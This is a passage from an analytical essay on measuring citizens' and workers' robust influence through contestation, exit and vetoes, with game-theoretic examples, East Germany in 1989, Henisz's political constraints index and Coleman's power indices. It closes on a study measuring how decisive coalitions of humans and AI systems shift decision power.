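In a further reply to Kolodny in 2026, Pettit argues that the people are a team that can carry out only the plans its constitution makes available, such as voting or supporting a legal challenge. He says they have no plan for jointly ceasing to check the state, just as drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

These replies are convincing for a person picked at random, but less so for an unpopular minority, because an election gives a hostile majority a ready-made plan for choosing a government that will persecute them. Ingham and Lovett come close to conceding this when they observe that popular control mostly moves discretion from officials to majorities rather than removing it. They leave open how to reconcile the majority's discretion with everyone's freedom. An observer who finds that citizens have firm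 control over their government should therefore check separately whether members of minorities can challenge it, and whether the people who hear their challenges answer to the same majority.

### Shared norms and acceptable policies

Ingham argues that Pettit also conflates two conditions of popular control. When Pettit states the theory, he requires the state to take a direction that every citizen who is willing to live on equal terms with others is actually disposed to accept. When he describes the institutions that would achieve this, he requires only that policy comply with the norms that everyone accepts. The second condition is much weaker, because a policy could meet it and still be unacceptable to every citizen, if each objected on a principle that some of the others rejected. Pettit points out that everyone will welcome the constraint that shared norms place on government. Ingham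 replies that people may accept such a constraint without accepting the policies that comply with it, as a student may accept a university's grading policy but not the grade.

Under the weaker condition, a government can drop a policy because a citizen has come to favour it, as in Ingham's example of the government that switched from x to z. To prevent this, Ingham considers a rule that policy may change from x to y only if some citizen has gained a reason for choosing y over x or lost a reason for choosing x over y. He proves that when there are at least three options, a government can obey this rule and respect all shared norms only if there is one citizen whose norms it always follows, whatever anyone else believes. Ingham would rather give up the rule than accept such a dictator.

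Effective contestation is therefore evidence of a limited kind of influence. If a court strikes down every policy that violates a shared norm, citizens can rely on the government to stay within certain bounds, even when it would prefer not to. Direct tests are better suited to measuring how closely the government's decisions within those bounds follow citizens' wishes.

### What an observer should record

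A channel of contestation deters power-holders only if they expect challenges to succeed. In the café example the owner won half the time, but a real success rate would depend on several steps, any of which could fail.

| What to record | What the observer should find out | What a hostile power-holder can do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether people learn of the decision and the real grounds for it | Interfere secretly or give a false reason |
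| Standing and cost to file | Who may bring a challenge, and what they risk in money, time and retaliation | Pick on people who cannot afford to object |
| Independence of the reviewer | Whether the power-holder appoints, pays or can remove the reviewer | Choose a reviewer who will agree |
| Power to reverse | Whether the reviewer can cancel the decision or only criticise it | Accept the criticism and keep the result |
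| Compliance | Whether the power-holder carries out rulings it dislikes | Ignore the ruling |
| Ability to organize | Whether people expect others to back a challenge, and have a way to coordinate | Deal with challengers one at a time |

Suppose that only one café owner in five would find out the real reason for losing the licence, and that the others do not appeal. The chance of a successful challenge falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the tribunal is as good as before. The mayor now intervenes if *v* is above about 2.2 instead of 12, and the number of mayors who would do so rises from one to six.

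Judicial independence makes people less dependent on any one person's goodwill. If a hostile mayor cannot choose the judge, an unfair decision survives appeal only if the judge happens to be hostile too, or most of the judges if several hear the case. This partly answers Moen's worry that a right of appeal only shifts people's dependence from the power-holder's goodwill to the judge's.

Compliance is hardest to secure at the top, where no higher official can enforce a ruling. Ingham and Lovett think that the most powerful officials obey the law in the end because citizens would otherwise vote them out or protest. The other channels therefore depend partly on citizens' ability to organize. A public judgment can make organizing easier, because citizens learn from it that the government has broken the rules and that others know this too. Even a hint of joint action can influence officials, as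 the letters to Chinese counties showed.

### The right to contest automated decisions

European Union law has included a right to contest certain automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that software makes without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. If a firm justifies such a decision by a contract or by the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

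The law on notice is fairly strong on paper, although an explanation does not change the decision. Firms must disclose that they make such automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

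Standing is narrower than it looks because the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A firm can try to avoid the right by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for firms to justify fully automated decisions, though its draft kept the right to contest them. A firm must normally handle a request free of charge and respond within a month.

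The weakest point is independence, since the human who intervenes acts for the firm that made the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that this person must have the authority to change the outcome. But a bank may review a refusal properly and still refuse again, because Article 22 does not entitle anyone to a loan. The right therefore helps mainly when the software has misjudged an applicant the bank would be happy to lend to. If the bank is determined to turn the applicant away, repeating the refusal takes only some of an employee's time.

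An applicant who cannot resolve a dispute with the firm can complain to an independent data protection authority or go to court. Fines for violating people's rights under the regulation can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even so, a firm may not comply. In the Austrian case, a court found in a final decision that the credit agency had not given an adequate explanation, but the customer had to go back to court to have that decision enforced.

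People rejected by the same software also struggle to organise, because they usually do not know about each other. Each sees only their own refusal, which could have been a mistake or bad luck. The regulation allows non-profit organisations to bring complaints on people's behalf, and an organisation that collects enough refusals may find a pattern that no single applicant could see.

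## The case for measuring exit

Someone whose bank refuses them a loan can contest the decision or apply to another bank. To apply elsewhere, they don't need a tribunal, other complainants, or anyone's agreement that the first bank was wrong. A bank that needs its customers' business also has a reason to treat them well in the first place.

### Leaving as a check on power

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Voice includes contestation, but also letters and complaints that no one has a duty to review. Hirschman's best-known warning is that exit can weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who would have complained most effectively are often the first to move their children to a private one.

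In *Exit Left* (2017), the republican theorist Robert Taylor emphasizes the less famous half of Hirschman's argument, that complaints work best when they carry a threat, and that leaving is one of the main threats people can make. A wife can answer back to a domineering husband more safely if she could divorce him, find work and rely on the courts to keep him away. In Taylor's view, exit restrains a power-holder only if the law allows it, people can afford it, and their departure would hurt the power-holder.

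Mark Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that rights to leave can give people power with little effort, particularly those who have no effective voice. A person can leave a political party or change doctors without the time, education and contacts that campaigning takes. But Warren and Pettit both doubt that people can restrain a state by leaving it, because moving is so hard.

In *Domination and Distributive Justice*, the political theorist Frank Lovett (2009) describes domination as arbitrary power over people who depend on the person wielding it. He argues that the more people would lose by leaving a relationship, the more they depend on it and the greater the domination. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, quotes Lovett's limiting case, a perfect market in which people lose nothing by leaving, so nobody depends on or dominates anyone. Real markets fall short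 of this, but Taylor still prefers subsidising exit to regulating workplaces, because officials with enough discretion to protect workers inside every firm could abuse it.

Being able to leave easily can protect people without giving them influence. A tenant who could move to an equally good flat without expense or difficulty has little to fear from her landlord, even if the landlord would ignore any request she made. Lovett's measure would rightly show no domination here, but S(*d*) would be zero.

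### A game of exit and voice

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turn Hirschman's argument into a game that shows when leaving brings influence and when it is only an escape. The players are a government and a citizen, but they could equally well be an employer that has just cancelled a bonus and the engineer who lost it.

The bonus is worth 1 to the engineer and 1 to the employer. The engineer can leave, accept the loss in silence, or complain, which lowers her payoff by *c* because it takes effort and carries risk. If she complains, the employer can restore the bonus or ignore her. If it ignores her, she can leave or stay. *E* is her payoff from leaving, relative to a payoff of 0 for staying and accepting the loss. *L* is what the employer gains by keeping her.

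| What happens | Engineer's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves without complaining | *E* | 1 |
| She accepts the loss in silence | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the employer restores the bonus | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the employer ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, the employer ignores her, and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

We can solve the game by working backwards from the last decision. Suppose first that *E* is 0.3, *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 1.5. If the employer ignored the engineer's complaint, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying −0.2. The employer would therefore get 1 by ignoring her and 1.5 by restoring the bonus, so it would restore the bonus. Knowing this, she expects 0.8 from complaining, 0.3 from leaving at once and 0 from silence, so she complains and gets the bonus back.

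Now suppose *L* falls to 0.7, perhaps because the firm has a queue of applicants. The engineer would still leave if the employer ignored her complaint, but the employer would rather keep the bonus, worth 1, than the engineer, worth 0.7. Complaining would therefore leave her with 0.1, so she leaves at once and gets 0.3.

In the final case, *L* is 1.5 again but *E* is −0.1, so her best alternative is slightly worse than staying without the bonus. If she complained and the employer ignored her, she would stay, because staying would give her −0.2 and leaving would give her −0.3. The employer could then keep both the bonus and the engineer, for a total of 2.5, compared with 1.5 if it restored the bonus. She therefore stays and says nothing, because she would lose 0.2 by complaining and 0.1 by leaving.

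A complaint succeeds only if the engineer can credibly threaten to leave (*E* > 0) and the employer depends on her (*L* > 1). She must also prefer a successful complaint to leaving, which requires *E* to be at most 1 − *c*, or 0.8 in these examples. This condition may explain why rich people often leave a repressive country when they could have made its government back down.

Hirschman thought people often decide whether to leave based on how likely their complaints are to work. Clark, Golder and Golder reverse this, because in their game complaints work only when the power-holder expects the person to leave if the complaint is ignored. They also disagree with writers who treat a good outside option as sufficient for bargaining power. The second engineer has the same outside option as the first, but she can use it only to leave the firm, not to get the bonus.

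### Adding goodwill to the game

The employer in this game has no feelings about the engineer. Goodwill can be added to Clark, Golder and Golder's model with one more term, *g*, the satisfaction the employer would get from giving the bonus back. Restoring the bonus is then worth *L* + *g* to the employer, and *g* is negative if the employer is spiteful.

If the engineer would otherwise leave, ignoring her is worth 1 to the employer, who gives way if *g* + *L* > 1. If she would stay regardless, ignoring her is worth 1 + *L*, and the employer gives way only if *g* > 1. When she has no credible exit, *L* cancels out, so her value to the firm does not affect the employer's decision.

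| Engineer's position | Employer gives way if | Kind employer (*g* = 1.2) | Lukewarm employer (*g* = 0.5) | Indifferent employer (*g* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.3, *L* = 1.5 | *g* > −0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *E* = 0.3, *L* = 0.7 | *g* > 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *E* = −0.1, *L* = 1.5 | *g* > 1 | Yes | No | No |

A researcher who visited while the employer was kind would see three engineers complain and all three get their bonuses back. S(*d*) would be 1 for each of them, assuming the employer restores a bonus only if the engineer wants it back. When *g* falls to 0, only the first engineer still gets her way, and this is her robust influence. She would get her way even with an employer that disliked giving in, as long as its spite was worth less than 0.5.

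*L* can also change with the person in charge. A new manager who plans to close the engineering department will not pay much to keep an engineer, even if the old manager would have. Similarly, Clark, Golder and Golder suggest calling the state itself dependent on a group only if every government that could feasibly take office would depend on that group. By the same standard, the first engineer's influence is robust only if *L* would stay above 1 under any manager she might realistically face.

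### Why the most powerful may be silent

So far, the game has begun after the employer takes the bonus. In an extended version, Clark, Golder and Golder let the power-holder first decide whether to take it, and they reduce the power-holder's payoff if the other player complains. If the employer leaves the bonus alone, it gets *L* and the engineer stays.

An indifferent employer does not take the first engineer's bonus. If it did, she would complain and it would give in, ending up with 1.5 minus the cost of the complaint instead of 1.5. It takes the second engineer's bonus because 1 is more than 0.7, and she quits. It also takes the third engineer's bonus, and she stays and says nothing.

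A power-holder that depends on people with credible exit therefore does not take anything from them, so they have no need to complain. *Taking Voice Seriously* (Schoppa, 2022) recounts Clark, Golder and Golder's example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask, because they knew it could take its capital abroad.

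This is a serious problem for any measure of influence that counts complaints, lobbying or protests, since the most powerful people may do none of these things. The powerless also keep quiet, because they expect complaining to achieve nothing. Goodwill makes the problem worse. An employer with *g* above 1 would leave even the third engineer's bonus alone, although she could do nothing if it changed its mind. She and the Wallenbergs would both be treated well and have no reason to protest, like the slave of a benevolent master. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out what would happen if each left.

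We can infer something about *E* from how people behave after a loss, but little about *L*. In the basic game, anyone who silently accepts a loss lacks a credible exit. Someone who leaves has a credible exit, but they may have left because complaining was too dangerous or the alternative was too good, so the power-holder may or may not have depended on them.

Some historical evidence fits the model. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments respected the interests of industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, who could go elsewhere, while preying on the rest of the population. Foreign aid is another test, because donors can also threaten to leave. Their threats are not credible when they need the recipient as an ally, and Clark, Golder and Golder cite studies that link aid to democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it. The aid evidence is only suggestive,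 because the end of the Cold War brought many other changes that could have encouraged reform.

### East Germany in 1989

After building the Berlin Wall in 1961, the communist government of East Germany faced little open protest for almost three decades. Most observers thought it was stable and needed little support from its citizens. Then Hungary began opening its border with Austria in May 1989, and tens of thousands of East Germans eventually left that way. Others stayed and demonstrated. On 6 November more than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the government opened the Wall a few days later.

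Clark, Golder and Golder argue that the opening of the Hungarian border gave East Germans a credible exit, and that the government's response revealed how much it depended on them. That dependence (*L*) had been high for years, but nobody could see it while the citizens' payoff from leaving (*E*) was negative. They warn against concluding that a government does not need its people just because it can safely ignore them.

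Even with the Wall in place, at least 10,000 people moved to West Germany every year, many with official permission. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* uses more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications to find out who got it. Active opponents of the government and pensioners had a better chance of approval, while professionals had a worse one. Officials also punished opponents for applying. In terms of the game, the state released people it would gain little by keeping and kept those it needed. An observer who counted departures would have overestimated East Germans' power, because the government could grant or refuse these exits as it liked and used them to get rid of critics.

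The events of 1989 also surprised Hirschman, who had expected emigration to weaken protest, as it had seemed to do in East Germany for forty years. Hirschman (1993) returned to the case to explain why emigration and protest had suddenly begun to reinforce each other. Pfaff (2006) argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass departures gave the people who stayed something to rally around.

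Other things changed that year besides the exodus. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) notes that the Soviet Union had just allowed political reform in Poland and Hungary, so protesting may have looked less dangerous. East Germans who saw so many neighbours leave may also have realised how widespread discontent was. And the hard-line leader Erich Honecker lost power in October to men who worried more about losing citizens. The government that gave way had little goodwill towards the protesters' demands, so the case is good evidence that people can have influence without it. But *E*, *c*, *L* and people's expectations of one another all changed within a few months, so we cannot tell how much of that influence came from the open border.

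### When leaving is possible but costly

Schoppa argues that making exit easier often makes power-holders less responsive, because people who cannot leave have more reason to organise. If exit were the source of influence, making it easier should always make power-holders more responsive. Suppose a dictator raises the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water and few people can move somewhere cheaper, so for most people the only remedy is to protest together. People who stay in one place for years also build friendships and associations that make organising easier.

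Schoppa expects reform when leaving is very easy or almost impossible, and little in between. On this view, if some parents can afford private schools but most would struggle to, too few leave to put pressure on the state school, and those who stay have lost their best organisers.

We can check the logic with numbers using Gehlbach's model. The leadership of an organisation chooses a policy between 0, which is best for the leaders, and 1, which is best for the members. If the members have not organised, the leaders offer them just enough to stop them leaving. If they have, each side gets half the gains from staying together. Suppose organising lowers the members' payoff by 0.3, and the leaders' payoff would be 0.2 if the members left.

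| What members would get by leaving | Do they organise? | Policy | What members get, after the cost of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the two sides would get 0.3 between them if the members left and 1 if they stayed, so there is 0.7 to share. The members' half is 0.35, which is more than the cost of organising. In the second row their half is 0.25, so they do not organise, and the policy gets worse for them. The dip that Schoppa describes therefore appears in the policy, but the members do better in every row than in the one before, because they no longer bear that cost.

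There is little evidence on real organisations. Gehlbach reports that Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found more protest in East German districts with more emigration, up to a point beyond which protest declined. Schoppa's curve has the reverse shape, but it describes reform, and a government may reform without any protest or ignore a great deal of it. Schoppa calls for experiments and observational studies of how organisations respond as leaving becomes easier or harder.

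Taylor accepts that making exit slightly easier can hurt the most vulnerable, since the better-off leave first and take their influence with them. He proposes to "double down" by giving poorer people vouchers, information or a basic income so that they can leave too. Schoppa doubts that this will work for schools or hospitals, because most people can reach only a few. Losing a single patient may also have little effect on a hospital, particularly when another takes the bed.

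Those who think all influence depends on exit could also reply that a government fears organised citizens only because they might stop supporting it. Clark, Golder and Golder count withdrawing support as exit, whether a citizen votes against the government, abstains, works less or emigrates. This broad definition makes it easier to accept that voice needs exit, but much harder to use exit as a separate measure. Under the narrower definition of exit as leaving for an alternative, Schoppa is right that people with nowhere to go can have influence if they can act together.

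A good alternative to membership may make cooperation harder. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, shows this for federations, whose member governments benefit from common rules but are each tempted to break them, for example by protecting local industries. Members cannot observe one another perfectly, so they rely on signs of cheating. When those signs are bad enough, they all retaliate by complying less for a time, which hurts everyone. A member with a tolerable alternative may leave rather than endure the punishment. To keep such members, the federation must use milder punishments, which deter less cheating.

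In Bednar's numerical example, three governments face a penalty of 2 and each holds back one-ninth of its full contribution. This amount is inversely proportional to the penalty, so halving the penalty to 1 would double the amount held back to two-ninths. An exit option worth less than a thriving union, but more than a spell of punishment, makes every member worse off, and if the option is good enough, the union cannot last.

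Strikers who could all find passable jobs elsewhere may leave before the employer gives in, and an employer that expects this has less reason to negotiate. Exit can therefore weaken the ability to organise that contestation depends on. But even when exit reduces what people could have won together, it protects each of them from a hostile power-holder, because nobody has to accept less than they could get by leaving.

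### Leaving one employer for another

A worker who can leave any particular employer may still have to work for one. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, drawing on the labour movement of nineteenth-century America, argues that workers in capitalist societies are under structural domination, meaning domination that comes from how society distributes property rather than from one person's hold over another. Because workers own no productive property, they have no reasonable alternative to working for someone who does.

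Suppose the engineer's bonus was worth 1 to her, every other firm has also stopped paying bonuses, and moving would leave her 0.1 worse off. Leaving is then worth −0.1, as in the game's third case, and her employer can safely ignore her, however many firms are hiring. Exit protects her only from an employer that treats her worse than others would, so it gives her no influence over what all employers do alike.

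In response, Taylor proposes giving workers alternatives to employment itself, through a basic income or a grant large enough to start a business. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, agrees that such policies could give workers reasonable alternatives but doubts that they would end the domination. An app developer who works for herself has no boss, but she cannot reach most customers unless Apple and Google admit her to their app stores on terms they set. Cities can be in the same position. In 2017, 238 of them competed to host Amazon's second headquarters, with offers that included tax breaks, new infrastructure and an exclusive airport lounge.

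Bryan therefore adds a test of independent production, which measures how far people rely on others' cooperation or permission to earn a living, and how far those others have to take their interests into account. Relying on others is harmless if they have to take one's interests into account. A basic income would help people pass the test only if it covered their basic needs, and Bryan notes that some pilot schemes pay around $6,000 a year, about what an American household spends on groceries. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that even a basic income that let workers give up employment altogether would not stop capitalists from dominating them.

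Many republicans reject the idea of domination by a structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they tend to hold that only agents can dominate, and competing employers do not usually form an agent with a will of its own. The limit on workers' influence is the same whether or not we call it domination. An observer can respect both views by stating which power-holder a claim about exit concerns. The engineer may have robust influence over her firm's overtime rules, if other firms have better ones, but none over the length of the working week.

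Some of Taylor's own proposals could also reduce workers' influence. Taylor would let employers dismiss workers at will, because he thinks protection against dismissal discourages hiring. If he is right, workers would have more jobs to go to and *E* would rise. But an employer that can easily dismiss and replace people may lose less when a worker leaves, so *L* could fall below 1 and workers' complaints could achieve less.

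### Estimating what each side would lose

*E* and *L* must be measured for a particular decision. Suppose a hospital withdraws a shift allowance worth €3,000 a year to a nurse. Another hospital still pays it, but moving there would cost her the equivalent of €1,800 a year in lost seniority and a longer commute. She would gain €1,200 a year by leaving, or 0.4 of the allowance, so her threat to leave is credible. The switching cost must include everything she would give up, such as friends at work, a pension or a visa tied to her employer.

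The quality and independence of the alternatives matter more than their number. Taylor points out that even a large city may have few hospitals, and that they often collude over nurses' pay, calling it "wage standardization". If they all withdrew the allowance together, the nurse would lose €1,800 by moving and *E* would be −0.6. An observer who only counted hospitals would see no difference. It is therefore worth checking whether the alternatives have the same owner, follow the same agreement or tend to change their terms at the same time.

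The third thing to record is what the power-holder would lose if the person left. If nurses are scarce and replacing this one would cost the hospital €4,500 a year, *L* is 1.5 and the hospital should restore the allowance. If replacing her would cost only €2,100, *L* is 0.7 and the hospital can let her leave. Employers' records of vacancy lengths and spending on temporary cover can help estimate this loss. The estimate needs updating because a power-holder's dependence can change while people's alternatives stay the same, as when a government finds oil and no longer needs its taxpayers.

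Part of the loss usually comes later, so how much it matters to the power-holder also depends on how far ahead they look. Clark, Golder and Golder illustrate this with a government that raises a tax on investors who can move their money. The government can ignore their complaints and collect the higher tax once before they leave, or back down and collect the lower tax every year. For a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, backing down is worthwhile if the government values each year's revenue at least half as much as the previous year's. A ruler who expects to lose power within months may choose to collect the higher tax once, even if the country depends on those investors.

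Finally, an observer should find out whether people would leave one at a time or together. A hospital that can replace one nurse for €2,100 may have to close a ward if twenty leave in the same week. Each nurse's threat to leave is much stronger than her replacement cost suggests, but only if the hospital believes the others would go too.

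## The case for measuring vetoes

A nurse's threat to leave protects her allowance only if the hospital would rather pay it than lose her. If the hospital instead needed her signature to withdraw the allowance, and a court would make it keep paying if it went ahead without one, she could refuse to sign and keep working, however little the hospital valued her. Those who would measure vetoes therefore argue that a veto depends less on goodwill than contestation or exit does. Someone who contests a decision has to convince a reviewer, and someone who threatens to leave needs a power-holder that minds losing them, but a veto holder only has to refuse, provided that someone will enforce the refusal.

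The veto sets one of the two probabilities in S(*d*) to zero. The hospital cannot withdraw the allowance if the nurse opposes it, whatever its disposition, so S(*d*) is the chance that it would withdraw the allowance if she agreed. For a hospital determined to save money, that chance is close to 1. Her influence over the cut is therefore greatest when the hospital most wants to make it, whereas the residents of Board A lost nearly all their influence once the chair became indifferent. But a veto guarantees only that certain things will not happen, so it does not help her get a larger allowance. If the hospital does not want to give one, it will refuse whatever she prefers, and S(*d*) is 0.

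### Why another veto never makes change easier

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before a policy can change. Suppose a city spends €40 million a year on buses, and everyone prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. The mayor's ideal is €80 million, so she would accept any new budget between 40 and 120. The council's ideal is 55, so it would accept anything between 40 and 70. If both must agree, only budgets in the council's range can replace the present one. A finance board with an ideal of 30 would accept only budgets between 20 and 40. If the city needs the board's agreement too, no change is possible.

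Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player never makes policy easier to change. Any change that satisfies three veto players also satisfies the first two, so every change possible with three is also possible with two. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had argued in 1962 that more vetoes make policy more stable, as a reviewer for the Independent Institute points out.

The extra veto may also make no difference. A finance board with an ideal of 60 would accept anything between 40 and 80, which includes every budget the mayor and council could agree on. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) calls such a veto player absorbed, because its preferences lie between those of the others. Counting signatures would give three vetoes in this city, but the third adds no protection. People who fear what the mayor and council might do together need a veto holder whose preferences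 lie outside the range between theirs.

Tsebelis's French example shows this, and also how a government can bypass a veto. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand shared power with a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its decrees. A president from the majority's own side would have had the same power but no reason to use it. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto.

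When one person decides alone, policy changes with that person's preferences. In the city whose finance board wants to spend 30, the mayor could change her ideal from 80 to 50 or 200 and the budget would stay at 40, as long as the council and the board kept their preferences. If a new finance board also wanted to spend more, the mayor's views would matter again.

Tsebelis gives the European Union as an example of what happens when vetoes disappear. Its governments customarily decided unanimously until they signed the Single European Act, which introduced majority voting with a high threshold. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The timing fits the theory, though governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted more legislation.

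### Henisz's index of political constraints

The management scholar Witold Henisz (2000) used this reasoning in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* to score each country on how far investors could rely on its government's present policies. The score is 1 minus the government's discretion, which is the average range of new policies that all the veto holders would accept in place of the existing one.

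To calculate it, Henisz places policies on a line from 0 to 1 and draws each veto holder's ideal at random, along with the status quo. With two veto holders there are three points, which on average lie at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The status quo is equally likely to be any of them. If it is in the middle, one holder wants to move up and the other down, so they can't agree on any change and the constraint is 1. If it is at 1/4, the holder at 1/2 would accept anything up to 3/4, and so would the other. They can agree on a range of 1/2, so the constraint is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. By symmetry, it is also 1/2 if the status quo is at 3/4. The index is therefore (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

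The same steps work for any number *n* of veto holders from two upwards. The status quo is at one end of the line of points with probability 2/(*n* + 1), and the nearest holder will then accept a range of 2/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these gives the discretion, so the index is 1 − 4/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Henisz sets the index at 0 for a single ruler, who can always choose their preferred policy.

A simpler measure would be the average distance between the lowest and highest ideals, which is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). This is also the chance that the status quo falls between them, in which case no change is possible. Henisz's figures are higher because he also gives partial credit when everyone wants to move the same way but the veto holder nearest the status quo limits how far they can go.

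| Veto holders | Expected spread, and chance that no change is possible | Henisz's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 (0.33) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| 3 | 1/2 (0.50) | 4/5 (0.80) |
| 4 | 3/5 (0.60) | 13/15 (0.87) |
| 5 | 2/3 (0.67) | 19/21 (0.90) |

On either measure, the second veto holder makes the largest difference and each further one adds less.

These figures assume that the veto holders' preferences are independent, but they are not when one party controls several branches of government. A legislature completely loyal to the president adds no constraint. For cases in between, Henisz uses the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. In a country with a president and one chamber, he multiplies 2/3 by this chance if the president's side controls the chamber, since a divided majority is harder to manage. If the opposition controls it, he multiplies 2/3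 by 1 minus this chance, since a divided opposition is less able to block the president.

| Who controls the chamber | Two legislators differ in party 25% of the time | Two legislators differ in party 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The president's side | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| The opposition | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The adjustment can be large. In Bolivia in 1990, the opposition controlled both chambers. The country would have scored 0.80 if each chamber had been united, but both were so fragmented that it scored 0.21.

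Henisz's index gives an unchecked ruler a score of 0, however kind the ruler is, because the ruler's preferences may change or someone with very different preferences may take over. Robust influence matters for the same reason. Two established indexes, which relied more on how governments had behaved, gave good scores to countries in South and East Asia. Henisz gave many of them low scores because they had loyal legislatures, subservient courts and few formal vetoes, and thought that recent events there supported the lower scores. Henisz's index also responded faster to reform. When Peru, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea changed their institutions, their scores on it changed in the same year, while their scores on the other two changed up to five years later or not at all.

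However, Henisz averages over hypothetical preferences, giving each equal weight, while robust influence depends on the worst case. Actual preferences enter only through party labels. Two rival parties with almost the same programme count as independent, although dividing veto power between them would restrain very little. The *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz 2015) also lists agenda-setting rights, the political role of the army and the church, and informal institutions among the things the index leaves out. The vetoes the index counts belong to branches of government, and a legislature that can stop a president protects citizens only from what legislators also want to stop.

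### Blocking is not steering

In the 1960s, the sociologist James Coleman separated two kinds of voting power. A member's power to prevent action is the share of successful votes that the member could have defeated by switching from yes to no. The power to initiate action is the share of failed votes that the member could have passed by switching from no to yes. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, argues that later researchers wrongly treated the two as variants of a single index.

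Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the votes in a company, and a proposal needs 51 per cent to pass. They could vote in eight ways. The proposal passes in the three where the largest shareholder and at least one other vote yes, and fails in the other five. The largest shareholder could have defeated the proposal in all three cases where it passed, so her power to prevent is 1. She could have reversed three of the five failures, those in which she voted no and at least one other shareholder voted yes, so her power to initiate is 3/5. Each of the other two shareholders could have reversed only one of the three passes and one of the five failures, so each has a power to prevent of 1/3 and a power to initiate of 1/5.

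| Shareholder's votes | Power to prevent (51 needed) | Power to initiate (51 needed) | Power to prevent (100 needed) | Power to initiate (100 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3/5 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 49% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 1% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/7 |

The shareholder with 1 per cent has as much power as the one with 49, so shares of votes are a poor guide to either kind. For the same reason, workers with a third of the votes on a company board cannot block anything under majority rule if the other directors vote together. In the last two columns, the company requires unanimity, which gives every shareholder a veto. The small shareholders can now block everything, but only one of the eight ways of voting leads to action, and each shareholder is less able to get anything done than before.

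John Maynard Keynes saw this trade-off during the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund. The United States, which then had 33 per cent of the votes, wanted major decisions to require 80 per cent so that it could block them. Keynes warned that the rule would limit American power to get changes as much as it would increase American power to stop them, but the United States got its veto. Leech calculates that under the fund's later 85 per cent requirement for special decisions, the United States has total power to prevent action and almost no power to initiate it.

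A veto holder can sometimes bargain for changes, as presidents do when they threaten to reject a bill, but only while others want something that needs the holder's consent. A veto over a group's decisions also doesn't protect the holder from what each member may do alone. In Coleman's example, any farmer can pollute a stream, but stopping the pollution takes a majority. Giving every farmer a veto over joint decisions would make the stream harder to clean.

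In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968), like Henisz, ignores what people want and counts every combination of votes equally. The paper applies this method to the United Nations Security Council and finds that the Council's rules left it almost unable to act. Coleman adds that the analysis shows what power the rules give people and cannot by itself predict how they will behave.

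### Decisive coalitions of people and AI systems

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, used a similar approach to measure how much people still decide as AI systems take on more decisions. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, starts from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Anyone who belongs to every minimal coalition has a veto, as the largest shareholder does in Coleman's terms.

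Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can erode human agency. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, and agenda control lets AI systems shape which options people see.

A hypothetical loan panel that decides by majority shows how the metrics work.

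| Members of the panel | Size of a minimal coalition | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans and 2 AI systems | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
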